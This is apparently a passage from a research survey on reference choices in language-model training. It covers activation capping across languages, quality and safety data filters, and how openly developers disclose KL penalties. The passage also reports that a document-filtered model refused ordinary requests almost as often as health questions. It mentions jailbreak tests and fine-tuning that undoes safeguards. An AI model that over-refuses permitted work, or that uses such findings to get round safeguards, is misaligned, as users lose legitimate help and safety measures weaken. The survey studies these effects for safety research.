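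The agreement with English follows how common a language is online. Yoo and colleagues used each language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, to estimate how much training text it has:

| Share of Common Crawl | Languages | Average cosine with English axis | Role responses fully in character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | 11 | 0.846 | 82% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 0.777 | 68% |
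| Under 0.1% | 9 | 0.577 | 38% |

The rank correlation between a language's share and its cosine with English was 0.774. The axes for rare languages rest on fewer responses (last column), which might explain the correlation, but it was still 0.774 when Yoo and colleagues used every response, in character or not. It also held when they controlled for how closely a language's vocabulary resembles English. Part of the pattern may come from Qwen splitting rare languages into shorter tokens, which remained a significant predictor alongside the share of web pages.

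Chinese is the exception. Although it is one of the most common languages in the set, its axis has a cosine of only 0.62 with the English one and an average of 0.51 with the other 29. The Chinese default also lies further from the role-playing responses than the default in any other language. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's Chinese developer may have trained it to follow stricter rules in Chinese, for example on politically sensitive subjects, and that this became part of the Chinese Assistant. They could not test the idea because they had no access to the training data.

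They then compared each language's average default activations with the English threshold at the layers that Lu and colleagues capped. Only the English average was above the threshold. An English cap would therefore alter the model's ordinary state in all 30 other languages, and the change tended to be larger for rarer languages (rank correlation 0.831).

Yoo and colleagues measured these positions but did not run the cap, so its effect on answers in languages such as Swahili is unknown. There is some reason for concern, because at a cosine of 0.378, a one-unit push along the English axis moves the model only 0.378 units along the Swahili axis and about 0.93 units perpendicular to it. However, that cosine comes from layer 32, and the gap between common and rare languages narrows in later layers, where capping takes place.

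Calibrating a threshold separately for each language, as Yoo and colleagues suggest, would leave more of these defaults alone, but it would also accept each one as normal. Models tend to comply with harmful requests more often in languages with less training text, so a Swahili threshold might preserve a weakness that an English one would correct. In Yoo and colleagues' jailbreak tests, steering along a language's own axis generally had a slightly stronger effect than steering along the English one.

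Translation is the weakest part of the study. GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts and questions, and no native speaker checked the translations. A stilted translation could change how the model plays a role or answers by default. The repeat extraction in Swahili would not reveal this if both runs used the same translations, since they would share the same mistakes.

### What the capability tests leave out

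None of the four benchmarks measures how well a model plays a character or tells a story, although the axis separates the Assistant from this kind of behaviour. Lu and colleagues found that requests for a particular authorial voice, such as making a passage rougher and more ironic, were among the messages that moved models away from the Assistant. Because a cap acts on a single number, it would push back about as hard on a model playing an angel as on one playing a demon.

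Some of the results are reassuring. Conversations about writing mostly stayed within the Assistant's range, though Gemma drifted in some of them. When a user asked the capped Qwen to play a broker of insider information, it took the role but either steered the conversation toward legal alternatives or refused. So capping doesn't prevent all role-play, though nobody graded how convincing the broker was.

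Research on related directions suggests that keeping a model's persona within a normal range might make its answers less creative. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) describes a feature inside GPT-4o that is most active at the start of the assistant's replies. A language model compared steered answers and described those steered toward the feature as "clear, neutral, practical advice" and those steered away from it as "creative, abstract, and whimsical".

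*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined the features that are active when Gemma-3-4B answers as the Assistant, plays a persona or writes a story. The Assistant and story settings shared almost no features, only one to seven at each of the three layers studied. Strengthening certain Assistant features made the model comment on how it would write a story instead of writing it.

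Practical uses besides fiction are also at stake. Developers test AI agents on simulated users, which are language models playing customers or students. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen 3.5 9B write requests for 100 tasks and scored the requests from 1 to 5 on how closely they resembled real users' messages. Steering toward the assistant lowered the average from 1.51 to 1.05, and steering toward the user raised it to 3.76. The drop was small partly because the unsteered model already scored near the bottom of the scale.

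These three studies constantly steered features or directions other than the Assistant Axis, whereas a cap acts only below its threshold. How much capping degrades a model's output, if at all, therefore remains unknown. The easiest way to investigate would be to count how often the cap intervenes while a model writes harmless fiction. If it never does, the text is exactly what the uncapped model would have produced. If it often does, researchers would need to compare stories from the capped and uncapped models.

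Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide a way to do that in *ANIMASK*. They froze 40 books and scripts partway through, had six models play the characters from that point, and compared the results with what the author wrote. Even without capping, the models' stories were flatter and colder, and only 7 of 240 ended with a goal achieved. They also checked what the model would do at 3,846 decisions with the character's persona removed. When this default fell outside what the persona called for, it was usually more cautious. If the cap strengthens the default, capped characters should follow it instead of their persona more often in the same scenes.

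Existing role-play tests would also help. *RoleCDE* (2026) describes RoleBench, which measures whether responses follow role instructions and stay consistent with a character's identity and background. *PersonaArena* (2026) uses Qwen3-32B for the supporting characters and found that replacing it with GPT-4.1 barely changed the lead models' rankings. Researchers could therefore keep the supporting model fixed and compare Qwen with and without the cap in the lead role. For informal comparisons, Neuronpedia's *Assistant Axis* (2026) lets anyone chat with default and capped versions of Llama side by side.

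Any such test should score harmless and harmful characters separately. The developer may have wanted the model to play a ransomware seller less convincingly, but getting worse at playing a ghost would be an unwanted side effect.

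## Reference corpora in quality and safety filters

Quality filters keep text that resembles a reference corpus, while most safety filters remove text that resembles harmful examples or fits a definition of harm. Because both measure resemblance, a quality filter can reject good writing that differs from the reference corpus, and a safety filter can reject harmless writing that shares words with dangerous writing.

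### What a quality score measures

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the classifier that OpenAI used to filter web text for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The reference corpus contained about 240 million words, divided equally among Wikipedia, books and web pages that were popular on Reddit. They trained the classifier to distinguish this corpus from an equal amount of unselected web text, using only the words and short phrases in each document. It was right about 92% of the time on text that was not in its training data.

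When the two classes are the same size and training is ideal, such a classifier's score is

score = P(text | reference) / [ P(text | reference) + P(text | web) ]

The score is the probability that a text came from the reference corpus, given that it came from either that corpus or the other source. Accuracy, clarity and usefulness affect the score only if they are more common in one source than in the other.

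Suppose a dialect makes up 0.1% of the documents in the reference corpus and 1% of those on the web. Among 100,000 documents from each source, 100 reference documents and 1,000 web documents are in the dialect. A classifier whose only feature is the dialect gives each of these documents a score of 100/1,100, or about 0.09. A threshold of 0.5 then removes every document in the dialect, whatever its subject.

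A real classifier also responds to subject and style. If these are independent of dialect, the ratios multiply. Suppose political news is five times as common in the reference corpus as on the web. A political article then scores about 0.83 in the majority dialect and 0.33 in the minority one, so the filter keeps the first and removes the second. To pass, an article in the minority dialect needs a combination of subject and style that is more than ten times as common in the reference corpus as on the web.

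*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3's developers sampled documents based on their scores, while the open corpus RedPajama used a cutoff of 0.25 with a different reference. At that cutoff, the political article in the minority dialect would pass, but an article in the same dialect on an average subject would still fail. Scores also depend on the balance of training examples. With ten web documents for every reference document, the dialect's score would drop from 0.09 to 0.01.

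### Audits of the early filters

Gururangan and colleagues ran their rebuilt filter on 910,000 articles from student newspapers at 1,410 US high schools. School newspapers suited the purpose because they are a single genre and the researchers could link each one to census data on its area.

An article's subject had a large effect on its score. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher on average than articles about food, after adjustment for length and pronouns. Articles about sports scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised the score by 9 points, and using words such as "I" or "you" lowered it by 5.

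Differences between schools were smaller. A school's average score was about one point higher for each doubling of local home values, and for each increase of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with a degree. Other things being equal, a school in an entirely urban county would score about 7 points higher than one in an entirely rural county. The regression explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and the sample included only schools that used a particular website template.

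The filter's scores also didn't match other measures of quality. It gave similar scores to factually reliable and unreliable news sources. On 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The essay question mattered far more, with essays about advertising scoring well above essays about travelling in a group. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

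Lucy and colleagues audited ten quality and language filters on 10.3 million websites with an "about" page. They used each "about" page to identify the site owner's interests, occupation and location, then scored another page from the same site. For most filters, they looked at which pages would be removed if a developer dropped the lowest-scoring 10%, and which would remain if a developer kept only the highest-scoring 10%.

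A quality filter with a reference corpus like GPT-3's would remove 33% of home inspectors' pages if it cut the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages, and would keep 37% of game developers' pages if it kept only the highest-scoring 10%. The favoured occupations depended on the reference. A filter trained only on pages popular on Reddit favoured game developers and data scientists, while one trained only on Wikipedia favoured sopranos and composers.

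What a filter keeps depends on its scoring method as well as its reference corpus. Lucy and colleagues compared the Wikipedia classifier with a filter that scores text by its perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia. The two methods' average scores for 50 topics had a rank correlation of only 0.38.

The researchers expected organizations to do better than individuals, because organizations can afford editors, but nearly all the filters favoured individuals. They also unexpectedly found no significant relationship between a country's wealth and its pages' scores. Location still affected filters meant to keep only English text, one of which was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from Eastern Asia as pages from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages did contain another language, but the filters also misclassified English text with foreign names as non-English.

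### African American Language in newer corpora

Both audits concern filters from the first few years of large language models. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 open corpora, including newer ones such as FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages selected for educational value. The study used an automatic classifier to find documents in African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak.

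It labelled about 0.03% of documents in the general web corpus FineWeb as AAL, but only 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu. AAL documents were therefore roughly 30 times rarer after selection for educational value. RedPajama-v2, which applies relatively little filtering, had the highest share, at 0.18%.

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters directly on documents from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen gave lower scores to AAL than to White Mainstream English, their term for the variety typically used on Wikipedia. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia in their reference corpus, which is surprising if Wikipedia contains little AAL.

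The documents' subject matter might explain these exceptions. Three AAL speakers checked a sample of the automatically labelled documents and found that many were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Lucy and colleagues had found that filters trained on Wikipedia favour pages about music, so such filters may have been responding to the musicians' names rather than the dialect.

The dialect labels are a weakness throughout. For the filter test, Deas and colleagues used documents that the classifier rated at least 80% likely to be AAL. In C4, an older web corpus, the AAL speakers found features of AAL in less than a third of the documents that scored this high. The AAL documents in the filter test were also about a third shorter on average, and both earlier audits found that filters favour longer texts. The test shows that most filters favour one group of documents over the other, but not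 how much of the difference is due to dialect.

Keeping every AAL document wouldn't give a model a fair picture of the dialect either. The annotators judged that 51% of the C4 documents with AAL features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. The annotators also judged that about a quarter of the documents with AAL features reinforced stereotypes, though they rarely agreed on which ones.

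### What quality filtering gains

Filtering for quality can improve a model's performance, and the audits don't show that developers should stop doing it. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on differently filtered versions of the same corpora. Their quality filter, which Google had used for its PaLM model, scored text by its resemblance to Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites. Removing the lowest-scoring 9% of C4 improved average question-answering performance by 2.5%. A model trained on less than half the data still did slightly better than one trained on all of it, while removing the highest-scoring text lowered performance by 3.1%.

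Rathi and Radford (2026) also relied on such selection. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, they trained their models on FineWeb-Edu because models trained on ordinary FineWeb did poorly on the biomedical tests the study needed.

A document's quality score is a poor predictor of its value for a particular use. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, academic and biomedical writing scored low, yet filtering helped most on questions from those fields, by about 6%. Books scored high, but filtering reduced performance on questions about them. A developer who cares about a particular subject therefore has to test the trained model on it.

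### Word lists and toxicity classifiers

Unlike quality filters, which look for text to keep, safety filters look for text to remove and assume that the rest is usable, which is why Longpre and colleagues call them negatively defined. Safety filters tend to let through harmful text that their examples or word list don't cover, while quality filters tend to discard good text unlike their reference corpus.

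The simplest safety filter is a word list. C4's developers dropped every document containing any word on a public list of obscenities and sexual terms. Deas and colleagues' counts for C4 with and without this step show that it removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those labelled African American Language (AAL). Some of these losses were intended, since the annotators found fewer inappropriate and stereotyped texts in the filtered version.

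A classifier can take more of the context into account. Longpre and colleagues used the Perspective API, a tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw that scores text from 0 to 1 for how likely people are to find it toxic. They removed documents above various thresholds, pretrained a model on what was left, and measured two things. One was how often the model wrote toxic text, and the other was how well it recognized such text after fine-tuning for that task. The table gives changes relative to a model trained on all of C4:

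| Filter | Data kept | Toxic text generated | Recognition of toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove scores above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Remove scores above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Remove scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Remove scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Word list | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% |
| Remove the least toxic text | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% |

The strictest filter halved toxic generation but produced the model that was worst at recognizing abuse. A company that needs a content moderator would want the model in the bottom row, which was trained on proportionally more toxic text. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier reduced toxic generation more than the word list did for the same loss of recognition.

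The figures for generation may be too favourable, because the Perspective API both filtered the training data and scored the results. Gururangan and colleagues cite research showing that its scores match the views of annotators who tend to see African American dialects as more toxic. If the filter removed harmless text in these dialects, the model would produce less of it, and the API would score this as a reduction in toxicity.

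Toxicity filtering also made the models worse at answering ordinary questions, by 2.0% at a threshold of 0.5. Having less data cannot be the whole explanation, since a quality filter that removed slightly more of C4 raised performance by 1.2%. But quality filtering also increased toxic generation by 7% to 11%. Books may be part of the reason, as they score high on quality and also contain a lot of profanity and sexual content. When a developer applies both filters, one can therefore undo some of the other's benefit.

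### The case for filtering hazardous science

The argument for removing hazardous knowledge from training data is stronger than the one for removing offensive language. Clever prompts or a little fine-tuning can undo unlearning and other safeguards added after pretraining. If the model never learned the hazardous knowledge, an attacker has to supply it. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and change their parameters, and the developer can't monitor or recall the copies.

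O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They first had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers that the makers of the WMDP benchmark had classed as hazardous biology. This gave a list of 6,178 terms. The stronger version of the filter dropped every document containing at least two of these terms. The weaker version sent those documents to a trained classifier, which selected the ones to drop.

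Training had two stages, a long one on web text and a short one with more scientific and instructional material. The table shows accuracy on hazardous biology in two formats. In the first, the model saw all four options, and in the second, the researchers compared the probability it gave to each answer separately. The general score averages four unrelated tests:

| Filter in the long stage | Filter in the short stage | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, answers scored separately | General score |
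|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Guessing gives about 25% accuracy, so the filtered models showed almost no useful knowledge when they could not compare the options. Their general ability barely changed. Creating and running the most compute-intensive filter took less than 1% of the training compute.

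The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of those safeguards, circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's activations on hazardous text. The same fine-tuning did not give the filtered models the hazardous knowledge they lacked.

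O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not very much, since anyone able to fine-tune a model could train for longer. They think good data would be harder to obtain. WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material could be even harder to put together.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the prompt included the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, so the two methods work best together, but no combination withstood both fine-tuning and a prompt containing relevant information at once. This weakness could be useful if the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer could give only trusted users access to a database of hazardous papers.

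Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), whom Rathi and Radford cite alongside *Deep Ignorance*, also found that removing documents can suppress knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Basketball and oil prices

The benefits came with many false positives. On a test set that included web pages, O'Brien and colleagues' word list caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Its terms included "coronaviruses" and "bioinformatics", which appear in much harmless writing.

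The word list was probably much less precise on the web as a whole. On its own, it removed 8.4% of the documents in the long training stage. When O'Brien and colleagues had the classifier review these documents and remove only those it rated at least 50% likely to be hazardous, the share removed fell to 0.94%, about one in nine of the documents the word list had flagged.

The classifier also made strange mistakes at the much lower threshold the researchers chose for their main experiments. Random samples of the removed text included a report on oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament cut short by COVID-19, and a programmer's question about protecting .NET software. Other removed documents were medical texts with obvious benign uses, such as a review of the causes of Crohn's disease.

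These errors hardly affected scores on the general tests, but those tests might not detect the lost knowledge. A model could score normally on commonsense questions and still answer less accurately about how the pandemic affected sport or the economy. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks miss. They regard the false positives as an engineering problem that better classifiers can reduce.

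### Filtering single tokens

Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents can preserve more harmless text. Suppose an article about hydroponic farming has 1,000 tokens, 50 of them about food poisoning. A document filter has to remove the whole article or keep all of it, while a token filter can remove only the 50 unwanted tokens.

A model can learn from the unwanted fragments. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from short phrases inside English documents. They tested token filtering by trying to remove medical knowledge, a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving the closely related subject of biology. In one version, the model still read the medical tokens but wasn't trained to predict them, and in the other, a placeholder replaced them.

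The models had up to 1.8 billion parameters. With medical tokens hidden, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Both filters were more effective on larger models. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance.

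In a separate comparison at 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability. The largest models still did slightly worse on biology questions after token filtering, though not on other subjects.

Rathi and Radford compared their filtered models with one that had gone through unlearning with RMU. Retraining a model to recover the medical ability took 13 times as many tokens after hiding the medical text as after RMU.

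A model can learn to refuse questions about a dangerous subject that was filtered from its training data, despite the possible objection that it has to understand the subject to do so. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer others. The model that had never seen the medical tokens refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. But the model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

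Their explanation is that refusal only requires a model to detect unfamiliar words, but toxic words also appear in harmless contexts, and a model needs training examples to tell the two uses apart. This would explain the loss of recognition in Longpre and colleagues' experiments. Filtering also limited Rathi and Radford's models, which could distinguish medicine from other subjects but struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. A developer could not easily have them refuse questions about one and discuss the other.

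O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar distinction between knowledge and behaviour. Precise knowledge comes from a small share of documents, which a filter can remove. But a model needs no particular knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request, and earlier attempts to filter out such behaviour sometimes left models easier to manipulate. If this is right, we can conclude little from the strong results for biology about whether filtering can make a model well behaved.

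### What the labels and thresholds assume

The examples that define a filter's target limit how good the filter can be. O'Brien and colleagues took their hazardous papers from the WMDP team, which had used some of the same papers to write the benchmark's questions. A low score on WMDP therefore shows that the filter removed the material the benchmark covers. Whether the filter also removed the knowledge an attacker would need depends on how well the benchmark represents that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues say they did not try to settle where acceptable biology ends.

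The examples were also nearly all scientific papers in English. To prepare the classifier for other kinds of text, the researchers had a language model rewrite the papers as lectures, exams and articles, and added labelled web pages. They did not do the same for other languages, and they suspect that this caused some false positives in translation exercises. The same gap could also cause the classifier to miss hazardous text in other languages.

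Rathi and Radford needed a label for every token, and labeling by hand would be very slow. They started with features inside another language model, Gemma 2 9B. They used Claude models to describe what each feature responded to and to classify which descriptions were medical. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of the chosen features, or if it was next to a medical token and activated one. They then trained a small classifier to reproduce these labels. Each step depends on how a model distinguishes medical content from other content.

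Even perfect labels would describe what a text is about, which isn't always what a model learns from it. Rathi and Radford note that some text improves a model's medical ability without containing medical knowledge. Similarly, data can pass a safety filter and still make a model misaligned.

The threshold determines how many harmless documents a developer will give up to remove a harmful one. O'Brien and colleagues set theirs at 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the text in the short training stage. If the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, this threshold implies that letting in one hazardous document is about as bad as losing 94 harmless ones. That ratio may be reasonable for text about biology that could contribute to a pandemic, but it would be hard to defend for text that contains swearing.

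Rathi and Radford chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which gives equal weight to catching medical tokens and to not flagging others. This is a fair way to compare filters in an experiment. But a developer removing dangerous knowledge would probably consider a miss much worse than a false alarm, and would have to decide how much worse before choosing a threshold.

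## What developers disclose about their references

Outsiders can judge a reference only if the developer discloses it. It is fair to call a choice of reference silent if the developer's report does not name the reference, explain it or mention an alternative. Few recent reports on open models omit all three, but most omit at least one.

### What the reports contain

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) gives one of the fullest accounts in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 also released the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. The European Open Source AI Index, an outside assessment of openness, describes Olmo 3's datasheets as well documented. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes detailed reports, including *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), but gives fewer settings. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026),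 on a family of Hebrew models, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), on an NVIDIA model, add some useful comparisons.

In the table, "not stated" means that the report's description of the relevant training stage does not give the information.

| | Olmo 3 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty in reinforcement learning | None | Yes, with a strength that can vary by subject; β not stated | Dicta-LM 3.0: 0.01 |
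| Model from which training measures KL | None | Not stated | DeepSeek-V4, final stage: more than ten specialist models; their weights not stated |
| DPO reference | The initial policy, with β = 5 | No DPO stage described | DeepSeek-V4: no DPO stage described |
| Data that preserves earlier behaviour | Web pages and PDFs kept from pretraining, about 27% of the midtraining data | Same mix as the previous model's long-context training | Nemotron 3 Super: 80% of long-context data from the phase before |
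| Filter examples and cut-offs | Named datasets and numerical cut-offs | Rules and model judgments for coding tasks; details not stated | DeepSeek-V4: data collection "undisclosed", according to NVIDIA |
| Reason given | Yes for the penalty and the preserved data; mainly precedent for the filter | Better results in mathematics with a weak penalty or none | Nemotron 3 Super: short texts added to repair slightly lower maths scores |
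| Alternative tested | Data mixes and quality cut-offs; no other DPO reference reported | Different KL strengths, without figures | Nemotron 3 Super: training first without the short texts |

These developers all publish reports on how they train their models, so the table cannot show how much Anthropic, OpenAI or Google disclose about their closed models.

Even a disclosed β can be misread. Ettinger and colleagues set β to 5 for Olmo 3, but they divide each response's log ratio by its length in tokens. The multiplier on the log ratio is therefore 5/500, or 0.01, for a response of 500 tokens and 0.001 for one of 5,000 tokens. Without accounting for that division, Olmo 3's β looks far stricter than the 0.01 to 0.1 that Yuan and colleagues used for DPO.

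Ai2's *Olmo 3 32B Think DPO*, a model page, offers the DPO checkpoint and links to the training code. The preference pairs are also public. For the reasoning models, the preferred answers came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a newsletter post on the release, describes this method as very similar to the one Hugging Face used for SmolLM3. The post also gives the intuition that a model learns from the difference between the two answers rather than from their overall quality.

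Ettinger and colleagues describe Olmo 3's quality filter in enough detail for others to criticize it. They trained the classifier on four collections of instructions, explanations and chatbot conversations as examples of good text, and on a sample of web text as examples of bad text. A web page may therefore score well partly because it reads like an answer to a question. They cite an earlier corpus, DCLM, as the precedent for two of the four collections. They found that repeating the highest-scoring documents worked better than keeping one copy of everything above a cut-off. In one example, they drop the lowest-scoring 40% of documents and use the top 5% seven times. Ai2 released the classifier, so outsiders could audit it as they did earlier filters.

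The developers also report how they chose the mix of topics. They trained many models of 30 million parameters on different mixes and used the results to predict which mix would do best on a set of test tasks. The method produced different mixes when they changed the tasks to emphasize coding, mathematics or question answering, so the choice of tasks helped determine the model's training data.

DeepSeek-V3.2's report describes its KL divergence estimate in enough detail for a reader to reproduce it, but does not identify the reference model or give the value of the penalty coefficient β. The usual estimate for a sampled token is r − ln r − 1, where r is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. If the reference model gives a token 10% and the policy has reduced it to 0.1%, r is 100, and the penalty pushes the token's log probability back up with a weight of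 r − 1, or 99. This weight grows without limit as the policy's probability approaches zero, which makes training noisy. DeepSeek multiplies the estimate by the policy's current probability divided by its probability when it generated the response. If that earlier probability was 1%, the weight falls to 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46.

A paper's formula or logs can include a KL penalty that training didn't use. *DeepTool* (2026), a paper on teaching models to use tools, includes a KL term in its objective, but its table of settings gives the term's coefficient, β, as 0.0. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on health conversations, and its logs contain a KL coefficient of 0.1 that never entered the objective.

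### Training without a KL penalty

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the KL penalty as a typical part of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The convention is different for reasoning models, which train largely on problems with checkable answers. Ettinger and colleagues describe removing the penalty as common practice. They justify this by saying that removal allows larger changes to the policy and did not lead to over-optimization or unstable training, though they give no figures alongside this claim. The developers of GLM-5 and of Moonshot AI's recent Kimi models also removed it. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) lists five training runs on tasks such as coding, tool use and reading charts, none of which had a KL term.

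The penalty is less necessary when answers can be checked, because the policy has fewer ways to earn reward for bad work. But about a fifth of the prompts in Olmo 3's reasoning runs were general conversation, and a language model graded those answers. A language model grader is usually easier to exploit than a check against a known solution, so these runs tested training without a penalty somewhat harder than mathematics alone would have.

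Removing the penalty can also make training fail. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) tested this with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. When rewards were rare and came only at the end of a response, GRPO without a penalty collapsed, and its errors increased as training went on. The experiments trained models from scratch, so there was no earlier behaviour to preserve. The penalty held the policy close to the version that had just generated the responses, which kept training stable while several updates reused them. The finding therefore does not contradict the Olmo result, but it suggests that a developer might need a penalty for stability even without wanting to preserve anything about the original model.

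DeepSeek went further with V4. It trained separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then combined more than ten of them into one model by minimizing

w₁ · KL(model ‖ specialist 1) + w₂ · KL(model ‖ specialist 2) + …

averaged over the model's own responses. *DeepSeek-V4* replaced an earlier stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks with this method, on the grounds that mixed training and merging the specialists' parameters often degrade performance. The specialists are training targets, so the KL terms move the model away from its starting point wherever a specialist differs from it. The weights determine whose behaviour prevails when specialists disagree. DeepSeek says only that they typically depend on each specialist's importance. For the specialists' own reinforcement learning, the report refers readers to settings in the company's earlier papers.

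### What still keeps a model near its starting point

Dymetman points out that when β is zero, the objective no longer refers to the base model, so the policy can lose capabilities the base model had. The training procedure still favours policies near the starting point.

Training starts from the existing model and uses only responses that the current policy generates. Olmo 3's 7B reasoning run took 1,400 steps, each with 64 prompts and eight responses per prompt, for a total of about 717,000 responses. As in Cha and Cho's experiments, very rare behaviours may never have appeared in those responses, and so may never have been rewarded.

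Learning rates, which set the size of each update, are also small. The Olmo run used a rate of 10⁻⁶, one-fiftieth of the rate in the preceding SFT stage. But rates are hard to compare across reports. The Nemotron 3.5 Super runs used peak rates of 1 to 2 × 10⁻⁴, but they trained only a low-rank adapter, which restricts how the network can change.

Clipping limits how much a policy learns from one batch of responses. Under Olmo 3's settings, training on a batch stops raising the probability of a token in a successful response once the token is 27.2% more likely than it was at the start of the batch, and stops lowering the probability of a token in a poor response once it is 20% less likely. The limit resets with each batch, so it restricts how fast the policy changes more than how much it can change in total. Ten successive increases of 27.2% would raise a probability from 1% to about 11%.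 If training makes only one update per batch, clipping has no effect because the policy has not changed before that update. *DeepTool* omits clipping from its formula in that case. Olmo 3's reasoning runs used one minibatch per batch, so clipping may have constrained them very little.

Short training also limits how much a model changes. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the reasoning stage of training raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen3 on a 2024 mathematics competition from 70.1 to 85.1 in only 170 steps. But developers are training for longer. The RLHF Book estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, used about 5% of its total compute for post-training. By the end of that year, DeepSeek put its post-training budget for V3.2 at more than 10% of the pretraining cost.

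None of these restraints sets a fixed limit on how far a model can move from a chosen reference. During the 7B Olmo run, the KL divergence from the reference policy rose gradually, and no term in the objective penalized it. The learning rate and the number of steps still affect the final distance, but developers usually report them as settings for efficient training rather than as decisions about what to preserve.

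### Convention, secrecy and security

Convention can explain many of the omissions, because researchers rarely justify a choice they expect readers to recognize, such as using the SFT model as the DPO reference. But convention is a weak defence when the choice affects the result, as the choice of SFT checkpoint can. When conventions change, readers also have to guess what developers did. They would assume that a model was trained with a KL penalty if they relied on the textbook, but not if they followed recent reasoning models.

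Commercial secrecy is more likely to explain missing details about data. The RLHF Book describes leading research on these methods as "often hidden within large technology companies", and a competitor could save much work by copying a good data mix. NVIDIA's *deepseek ai deepseek v4 pro*, a page about the larger V4 model, marks the collection and labelling of the model's training data as "Undisclosed". This doesn't establish a commercial motive, since the developer might have withheld the information for legal reasons or never compiled it.

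Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for the missing β in DeepSeek-V3.2's report, because the company published its correction to the KL estimate, which is probably more useful to a competitor than β. DeepSeek found that different subjects benefited from different strengths of the KL penalty, so there may have been no single value to report.

Security is a good reason to withhold some details of safety filters. An attacker could use a list of hazardous documents as a reading list, or use the exact threshold to write harmful text that scores just below it. This reasoning does not apply to the name of a reference model, the value of β or the examples behind an ordinary quality filter. Developers can also disclose part of a safety filter. For example, O'Brien and colleagues published the threshold and error rates of their biology filter.

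Comparisons are often missing simply because experiments are expensive. Ettinger and colleagues say that reinforcement learning was too expensive for them to test the full range of datasets and algorithms. For the same reason, they reused the 7B model's data mix for the 32B model.

Readers can also infer little from an omission about what a developer considered internally. Ettinger and colleagues mention in a footnote that they tried further changes to their algorithm that did not consistently help, but they name only one. If a report this detailed leaves out most of its failed experiments, shorter reports probably leave out more. DeepSeek may have compared several reference models for V3.2 and published none of the results, or it may have used the default without discussion. Outsiders would need internal records or interviews with the developers to find out which.

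## Whether choosing a reference is a value judgment

A developer who accepts a default reference may not think of it as a decision about values. The argument that it is one has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The method needs a reference.
2. The developer's stated aim does not determine which one to use.
3. The candidates lead to differences in behaviour that people have reason to care about.
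4. Choosing one therefore takes a stand on which of those differences matter, even if the developer chose it for convenience.

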